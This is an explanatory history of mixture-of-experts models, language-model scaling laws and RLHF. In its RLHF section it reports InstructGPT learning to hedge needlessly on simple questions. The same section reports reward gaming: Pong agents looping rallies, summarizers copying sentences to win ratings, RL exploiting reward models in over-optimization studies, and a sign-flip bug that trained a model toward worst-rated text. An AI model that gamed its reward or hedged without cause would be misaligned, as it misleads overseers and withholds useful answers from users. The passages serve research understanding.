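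GLaM, from December 2021, used far more computation per token. It had 1.2 trillion parameters and ran two of the 64 experts in each expert layer, so 96.6 billion parameters were active for each token. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared the model with GPT-3 on 29 tasks. GLaM averaged 62.7 against GPT-3's 56.9 when the prompt contained no examples, and 68.1 against 65.2 when it contained several. It needed about half as much computation per token as GPT-3, and its training used 456 megawatt-hours of electricity instead of 1,287. Newer chips and more carefully filtered text account for some of these gains. Still, this was the first good evidence that experts work in a general-purpose language model like GPT-3. Du and colleagues called the design "a strong candidate for future scaling" and noted that such models were not yet common.

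### Whether the gains shrink with size

Two months later came the most thorough study so far, and many readers could have taken it as a reason to stay with dense models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind with three kinds of routing. Apart from a correction for very few or very many experts, they fitted this formula:

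log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

L is the prediction error, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. Both a and b are negative, so adding parameters or experts reduces the error. But c is positive, so additional experts help less as N grows. With the constants for the best routing method, going from 10 to 100 experts cuts the error by about 7% in a model with 100 million active parameters and by about 3.5% in one with 10 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters. For the other two methods it disappears at 85 and 83 billion, both less than half the size of GPT-3. The advice was to use routing in any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

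Clark and colleagues were more optimistic about routing than these numbers may suggest. It had helped at every size they tried, and they hoped it would be adopted faster. They also cautioned that they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cut-offs to rise with longer training.

That caveat turned out to be the important part. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the length of training vary and also the size of the experts. They define granularity, G, as the number of pieces into which one splits each standard expert. At G = 8 a layer has eight times as many experts, each an eighth as large, and runs eight times as many per token, so the arithmetic stays the same apart from the router's. They fitted:

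L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is now the total number of parameters outside the input and output tables, and D is the number of training tokens. With the paper's constants, raising G from 1 to 8 shrinks the middle term, the error due to limited model size, by about 7%. In one test, G = 16 was worse than G = 8 for the same training time because routing took up too much of that time. The common practice of making each expert as large as the network it replaces was almost never the best choice.

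According to the fitted curves, a well-designed MoE trained with 10²⁰ operations matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and the factor exceeds 40 beyond 10²⁵ operations. So the advantage grows with scale instead of vanishing. The figure of 40 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 3.7 billion parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, which beat dense models trained with six to seven times as much compute. But the direction of the correction seems right. Of the five earlier scaling laws for expert models listed in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), only the 2022 one leaves out the amount of data.

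### Smaller experts and shared experts

DeepSeek had arrived at small experts independently. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) starts from a layer with 16 experts, two of them active, which allows 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight active, and more than 4.4 billion combinations with the same amount of computation. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates why this helps with a simple example. To cover three topics in three languages with one expert at a time, a model needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language. If two smaller experts can run together, six are enough, three for the topics and three for the languages.

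DeepSeek's second change was the shared expert, which runs for every token. It can learn what all tokens need, such as common grammar, so the other experts don't each have to. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 256 routed experts in each expert layer and mostly did without the balancing loss. Instead, it added a small number to each expert's score when picking the top few, and lowered that number whenever the expert was overloaded. DeepSeek trained V3 further to make the reasoning model R1.

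| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Routed experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.3% | 2 of 2,048 |
| Switch (largest) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% | 1 of 2,048 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | 8% | 2 of 64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 2 of 8 |
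| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | 16 of 896 |

DeepSeek (2026) kept the same expert framework in V4. The two Kimi models come from Moonshot, another Chinese company. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot calls K3 the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Mistral's Large 4, from October 2026, has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. Mistral co-founder Arthur Mensch was one of the four first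 authors on the 2022 scaling study.

Small models also use experts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.7 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. Each of its 23 expert layers has 128 routed experts of 10 million parameters each, six of them active, and one shared expert of 20 million. The experts account for 29.8 billion of the total parameters but only 1.8 billion of the active ones.

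### Whether the early technique is the one that won

Gwern Branwen was sceptical of mixtures of experts in 2022. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that experts might finally become more than "parlor tricks to cheap out on compute" in models that handle many kinds of data. But Branwen doubted that a router sending each token to a few separate sub-models was the right approach, and suspected that much of the Chinese research on it was worthless. In a note added later, Branwen wrote that it had not been the right approach. The field had moved towards many small experts with a dense core, according to the note, and the best designs of 2025 were "scarcely recognizable" as relatives of the Switch Transformer.

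Leading models still use the mixture-of-experts technique of 2017, though not in the form the Switch Transformer gave it. For each token, the largest Switch model ran one big expert out of 2,048 and a thousandth of its parameters. In DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, a router still scores the experts and picks the top few, and the model adds up their weighted outputs, as in the 2017 formula. The 2017 work also had small experts. One of its language models had 131,072 experts of only about a million parameters each, and another, with 4,096, ran four at a time. Designers later moved to fewer, larger experts and then returned to many small ones. The early work lacked the shared expert and a good idea of how much computation each token should get.

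Wide adoption still took until 2024 or 2025, partly for engineering reasons. Chips are much faster at large, regular multiplications than at sending tokens to different places, and each expert sees only a fraction of every batch. Google could write its own compiler extension for GShard, while most other groups had to wait for shared tools. Fedus and colleagues also blamed the success of dense models, since few people had reason to take on a more complicated and sometimes unstable design while simply enlarging dense models worked so well.

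Mixtures of experts also became more economical as language models gained users. All the experts must be held in memory even when only a few are running, which is inefficient for a laboratory with a handful of users. A company that serves millions can spread the memory over many requests, so the computation per token matters more.

Training sets grew too. Shazeer and colleagues had already found that adding experts helps more when there is more training text, and DeepSeek trained V4 on over 32 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many as each model in the 2022 study. But *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that expert models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues' model had already translated English to Korean worse than a dense model did, after training repeated a few examples too often.

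At the end of 2021, a reader had good reason to expect that mixtures of experts would be widely adopted. The trillion-parameter goal of 2017 had been met within four years, and GLaM had beaten GPT-3 with less computation per token. A forecast of general adoption within two years would have seemed reasonable, though it would have been somewhat too early, at least for models with a published design. In February 2022, the best available formula made adoption look less likely, and only someone who took seriously the accompanying warning about training length would have kept the forecast.

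## Language-model pretraining and scaling laws

In early 2017 most language software was trained for a single task, on examples people had labelled for it. By mid-2020 a single network trained only to predict the next token could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic without further training. OpenAI took most of the steps in between and published each one, along with measurements of how fast prediction error fell as models grew. Forecasters therefore had unusually good evidence about prediction error, but much weaker evidence about what the models would be able to do.

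### From product reviews to web pages

| Model | Network | Parameters | Training text | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | Recurrent | About 80 million | 82 million Amazon reviews | Next byte |
| GPT-1 (2018) | Transformer | 117 million | 7,000 unpublished books | Next token |
| BERT, larger version (2018) | Transformer | 340 million | Books and Wikipedia | Hidden words |
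| GPT-2 (2019) | Transformer | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Next token |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Transformer | 175 billion | Filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia | Next token |

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network for a month on four GPUs to predict the next byte (usually one character) of a review. They thought it unclear whether such a low-level task could teach a network anything about meaning. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training had included no labels for this. A cut-off on that unit's value sorted film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all the units raised this only to 92.9%. When the team fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote praise or complaints. Presumably it learned the distinction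 because favourable and unfavourable reviews continue differently.

The method worked much less well outside retail. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, using 10,000 times as many labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple classifier based on short word sequences did slightly better. The team partly blamed the training text, because product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or location.

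Fourteen months later, OpenAI used a transformer and much more varied text. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained GPT-1 on novels and then fine-tuned it separately for each of 12 tasks, such as answering questions from school exams. It beat the best previous result on nine of them. Its average score on eight tasks was 74.7, which fell to 59.9 without pretraining and to 69.1 with an LSTM in place of the transformer.

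A short passage near the end of the GPT-1 paper describes tests of the model before any fine-tuning, which now look like the paper's most important result. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Performance on such tests rose steadily during pretraining. The researchers hypothesized that a network learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

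After 2018, most researchers favored the approach of Google's BERT over that of GPT-1. BERT, released four months after GPT-1, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, where GPT-1 had scored 72.8. BERT is poorly suited to writing text, but the leading tests didn't require writing. A reader at the end of 2018 had good reason to bet on pretraining, and equally good reason to bet on BERT's version of it, which today's chatbots and agents don't use.

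In February 2019, OpenAI presented GPT-2 as further evidence for next-token prediction. The model had more than ten times the parameters of GPT-1 and was trained on more than ten times as much data. OpenAI collected the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using only links that had earned at least three points. It mainly tested whether the model could do tasks without any training examples for them. On LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with a previous record of 59.2%. It could also translate a little between English and French, although a filter had removed all but 10 megabytes of French from its training text.

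OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called GPT-2's results on question answering, summarization and translation "surprising", but noted that specialized systems were still far better. GPT-2 answered only 4% of one set of factual questions correctly. OpenAI nevertheless expected performance to increase further with more compute and data. This counts as a dated public forecast, although it did not say when the improvement would come. GPT-3 confirmed it 15 months later.

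### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the design of GPT-2 almost unchanged and made it more than 100 times larger. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, added books and Wikipedia, and trained on 300 billion tokens. Their main question was whether a larger model would get better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt alone. Here is a prompt in the style of one of their tests:

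```
Remove the extra symbols to restore the word.
p.l!a/n e*t = planet
w-i n;d!o.w = window
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The model continues the text, and the most probable continuation is "succession". Its parameters don't change, so the examples affect the answer only because the model computes each next token from everything before it. GPT-3 restored 8% of words when it got only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Web text is full of lists and tables in which each line follows the pattern of the last, so learning to continue patterns helps a network predict it. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

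The gain from examples usually grew with model size. On LAMBADA, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, to 86.4%. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for the best fine-tuned system, which could also look things up. Readers asked whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

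Other results were poor. GPT-3 couldn't spell words backwards, and it scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. Although GPT-3 was expensive, it often scored below the best system for a task, and on several standard tests it was well behind smaller fine-tuned models.

### How error falls with scale

OpenAI had some reason to expect that the money would not be wasted. The first broad evidence came from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to train networks on successively larger parts of the same datasets, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four areas the error followed a power law over a wide range:

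error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants. For recurrent language models that predict words, b was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the error by 14%. Halving the error would take almost 40,000 times the data. For speech recognition, b was 0.30, so ten times the data halved the error.

Changing the network barely affected b. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a quite different recurrent design gave nearly parallel curves, one slightly above another. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs shift the curve down without making it steeper. However, later comparisons that measured error against compute found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs. At the end of 2017, a reader could already know that larger datasets and models would bring steady but quite slow improvement.

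Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, four months before GPT-3. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, outside the input and output tables, and found power laws for model size, data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the error would move by only a few percent. For compute, spent in the best way, the law was:

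L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.05

L is the loss, or average prediction error per token, and C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Going from one petaflop/s-day to ten lowers the loss from 2.66 to 2.37 and perplexity from about 14 to about 11. Any tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million.

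Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute would continue to bring a further improvement of only 11%. Brown and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, outside the range of the original experiments, and found at most a slight departure from the trend over another hundredfold increase in compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also knew that their formulas could not hold forever, since the loss can't fall to zero. Two of the formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, where one predicted a lower loss than the other allowed for the available data. The researchers said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

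### What the Chinchilla study corrected

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much data. Developers at several laboratories followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model were all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

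Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice was wrong. Model size and training data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three for ten times the compute. They checked this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run.

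Part of the error came from the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers gradually reduce the learning rate during training, and much of the final improvement comes as it gets small. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for all its models and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. But a run planned to be short would have finished reducing its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss. The experiments therefore understated what a model could learn from less data, which distorted the trend. Most of the models were also very small, and the best allocation shifts somewhat with scale.

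In 2017 Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grows more slowly than the dataset. Kaplan's team found the opposite and noted the disagreement. The two groups had asked somewhat different questions, since Hestness's group looked for the best model for a given dataset and Kaplan's looked for the best use of compute. Still, the disagreement gave a careful reader in 2020 reason to trust Kaplan's finding that loss falls with scale more than the team's recommended balance of model size and data.

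The corrected rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Developers now often deliberately use far more than 20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A 2020 forecast that dense models would keep getting larger would have been right for about two years and then badly wrong about the method.

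### The growth of training compute

To forecast dates from a scaling law, one must also know how fast compute will grow. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the time.

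Not everyone drew that conclusion from the data. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, found the growth in compute "astoundingly fast" and argued that it would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the same data could support the opposite conclusion, because if the progress since 2012 had needed 300,000 times as much compute, each further step might be very expensive. He compared this to drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but the flow of new drugs has not.

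The sceptics were right that compute would not keep growing at the rate in OpenAI's 2018 chart. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in the chart. Doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017 to May 2020 would have produced a factor of more than 500. Later estimates that covered more systems put the doubling time at around six months. That is still extremely fast, and expecting growth to stop would have been a larger mistake than extending OpenAI's line a little too far. The chart was also useful because it showed that companies were willing to pay for bigger runs, and much of what happened next depended on that.

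### From loss to abilities

None of these laws predicts which tasks a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in January 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". GPT-3 soon provided an example. The 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and other arithmetic less than 10% of the time. The full model, whose loss was almost exactly on the predicted trend, got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition.

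*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examined this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities. Predictable loss makes a large investment less risky, which gives companies a reason to build the next model. But no one can tell in advance what that model will be able to do, including what harm it might cause. Most of the researchers were from Anthropic, a company that was building such models.

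Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One case was the two-sentence word test that GPT-3 had failed. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, had seen no improvement on the test as model size increased. They reasonably suspected that next-token prediction itself was the obstacle and that a model reading in both directions, like BERT, might do better. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and the same kind of training as GPT-3, scored above chance, which showed that next-token prediction was not the obstacle.

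In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose that an answer has five digits, that a model gets each digit right with the same probability, and that only a fully correct answer counts:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
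| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The first column can improve steadily with scale while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic mostly disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

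This is a strong point about measurement, and forecasters can use it by tracking the probability of the right answer in small models, where the pass rate is still zero. The jumps still matter, because an accountant needs the whole sum to be right, and an agent may have to complete fifty steps without a serious mistake. No one published a forecast of GPT-3's arithmetic from partial scores before the model existed.

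Later work supports a position between the two. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss in advance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and predicted its pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. But it said some abilities remained hard to predict. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small differences in the set-up, such as the choice of validation text, could change the trend.

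By 2026 the argument about pretraining had also lost some of its practical importance. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability. Many forecasters now ignore loss and extrapolate trends in ability directly, as Cotra did with METR's time horizon.

### How language researchers received GPT-3

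According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern Branwen wrote two years later, the GPT-3 paper appeared on May 28, 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing". Critics thought it wasted a huge amount of compute for moderate gains on benchmarks, and one response was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Half a year later the paper had won an award, and researchers were saying they had predicted the results all along. By 2022, Branwen complained, people dismissed the same results as boringly obvious. If his account is accurate, this is a clear case of hindsight bias, but Branwen had argued for scaling in public since 2020 and had an interest in making its opponents look foolish.

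An oral history in Quanta Magazine, based on interviews with 19 current and former language researchers, is less one-sided. Christopher Potts of Stanford recalls trying to expose GPT-3 as a party trick with a few logic questions, then admitting to his group that it was more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on his students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He called this a "career-existential crisis". Yejin Choi found GPT-3's common sense "about two-thirds good", after GPT-2 had been close to useless.

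Others objected to how the work was done. OpenAI kept GPT-3 private and charged for access, and Sam Bowman recalls that researchers in the field disapproved for a while of papers mainly about it. Anna Rogers gave up a plan for a new benchmark because testing a company's model seemed to her like unpaid product testing. These objections concern what counts as science, and a researcher could hold them and still accept that GPT-3 worked.

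The two accounts differ on the first weeks. One researcher whom Quanta interviewed remembers GPT-3 as the paper that everyone had just read and was gossiping about, which is hard to reconcile with "no fanfare". In both accounts, though, opinions shifted when people could try the model themselves. The scores had been public from the start, but many specialists didn't understand their significance until they had typed in their own questions.

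All of this is recollection, so the written record from before GPT-3 deserves more weight. In April 2020 Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues noted that a recent doubling of model size had raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". A month later GPT-3 beat the record on that test by eight points without any examples, and by 18 with them. Bisk and colleagues had made a clear, public forecast from real data, but the data covered only one doubling and one test. The scaling laws published that January described the effect of many doublings on the loss.

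## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably do what its user asks. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that began in June 2017 with simulated robots and video games. People choose the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The method changed little between the robots and the chatbots, so a reader who expected early on that it would succeed would have been right. People disagree more about whether it mattered who developed it first.

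### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write a reward formula for scrambling an egg, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on judgments of this kind. An RL agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far too much for a person to watch, so the team trained a network to stand in for the person. This is the reward model. Three processes run side by side:

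1. The agent acts, and RL adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices made so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is:

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

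The predicted chance that the person picks the clip with the higher total depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% (2.72/3.72), and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The training error is calculated as in next-word prediction, so with a difference of 1 it is 0.31 if the person picks the clip with the higher total and 1.31 if not. The formula dates from 1952 and works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points gives the chance of winning.

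In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward.

Training on human preferences had mixed results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it did worse than ordinary RL even when trained on simulated choices that followed the score exactly. But the feedback was cheap to collect. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the team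 estimated that one game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing.

One experiment exposed a weakness that later reappeared with language models. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model had no data on the behaviour the agent developed afterwards. Some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

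The basic idea was at least five years old. Earlier researchers had tried it on small problems with hand-written features, and Christiano and colleagues described their contribution as scaling it up to deep RL.

### PPO

In July 2017 OpenAI published proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm that later work on language models used. Repeated RL updates on the same data can change an agent too much and ruin it. To prevent this, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divided each action's new probability by its old one and removed the incentive to push this ratio above 1.2 or below 0.8. If an action had a probability of 10%, for example, there is no incentive to raise it above 12% in that round. On seven robotics tasks, where random behaviour scored 0 and the best run 1, agents averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. An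 older method, TRPO, also limited the size of updates but was much more complicated, while PPO needed only a few changed lines of code. Over 49 Atari games, a rival called ACER had the better final score in 28 and PPO in 19. PPO probably became the default more because it was simple and reliable than because of its final scores, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lists it among the most popular algorithms of its kind.

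### From games to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers read four continuations of a passage from a novel and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. They preferred text from a model tuned on 5,000 such choices over the original model's text 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

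The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked the output of a program that just copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries from the model accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Copied sentences are also quick to check, which helps labellers who are in a hurry. The reward model had learned what the labellers preferred, which was different from what the researchers wanted.

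RL can also exploit the reward model itself, by finding strange text that it happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier work on music and dialogue:

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the tuned and starting models give to the text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and the tuned model is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so with β = 0.1, the value used for news, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. The best model under this rule multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Text that the starting model would almost never write therefore stays rare unless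 it scores very highly.

Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" In another run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the two reversals kept the text fluent while training the model to write whatever labellers rated worst. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished.

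A year later, the same group fixed much of the labelling problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and collected choices in large batches to check their quality. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote summaries that people preferred 61% of the time to the ones Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a model ten times larger, trained to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference rate by only about five percentage points.

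### When the reward model is pushed too hard

Stiennon and colleagues also weakened the penalty step by step to see how far they could trust the reward model. The summaries got better at first and then worse, while their predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model favoured. This effect, called over-optimization, is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

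Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect cheaply by letting a large reward model play the part of the human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those. In the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. The score from the large one then followed:

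true score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the small reward model, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, the average of the logarithm in the penalty above. The score rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, so it was a forecast in the strict sense, and it held up well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

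Larger reward models and more comparisons made over-optimization less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty helped only in the way that stopping the training early would, though the team warned that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in newer methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

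### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to the range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. Ranking was an efficient use of their time, because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the researchers used PPO with the drift penalty to train the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

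Labellers preferred the answers of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Tuning the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

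The small model followed requests better than the large one, but it did not know more. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of other story requests, which was a plausible continuation of the text but useless to the customer. InstructGPT wrote the story. Training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard language tests, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RL stage recovered most of the loss. The labellers had instructions to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and the model learned to hedge even on simple questions. For example, when asked what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this.

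### Would it have happened anyway?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in much the same way. Its success started an argument about the people who had developed the method, many of whom worked on AI safety. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work against the charge that it had mainly sped up the AI industry.

A critic in the comments argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic wrote that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built such a system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. Training on demonstrations alone would also have given developers less control over a chatbot, such as whether it made offensive remarks.

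Christiano replied that training on good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that two successive OpenAI models, one tuned without RLHF and one with it, differed only modestly. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had not noticed how capable language models had become, and that people would soon have noticed anyway. He also doubted that everyone else would have ignored the method. John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was an RL specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3.

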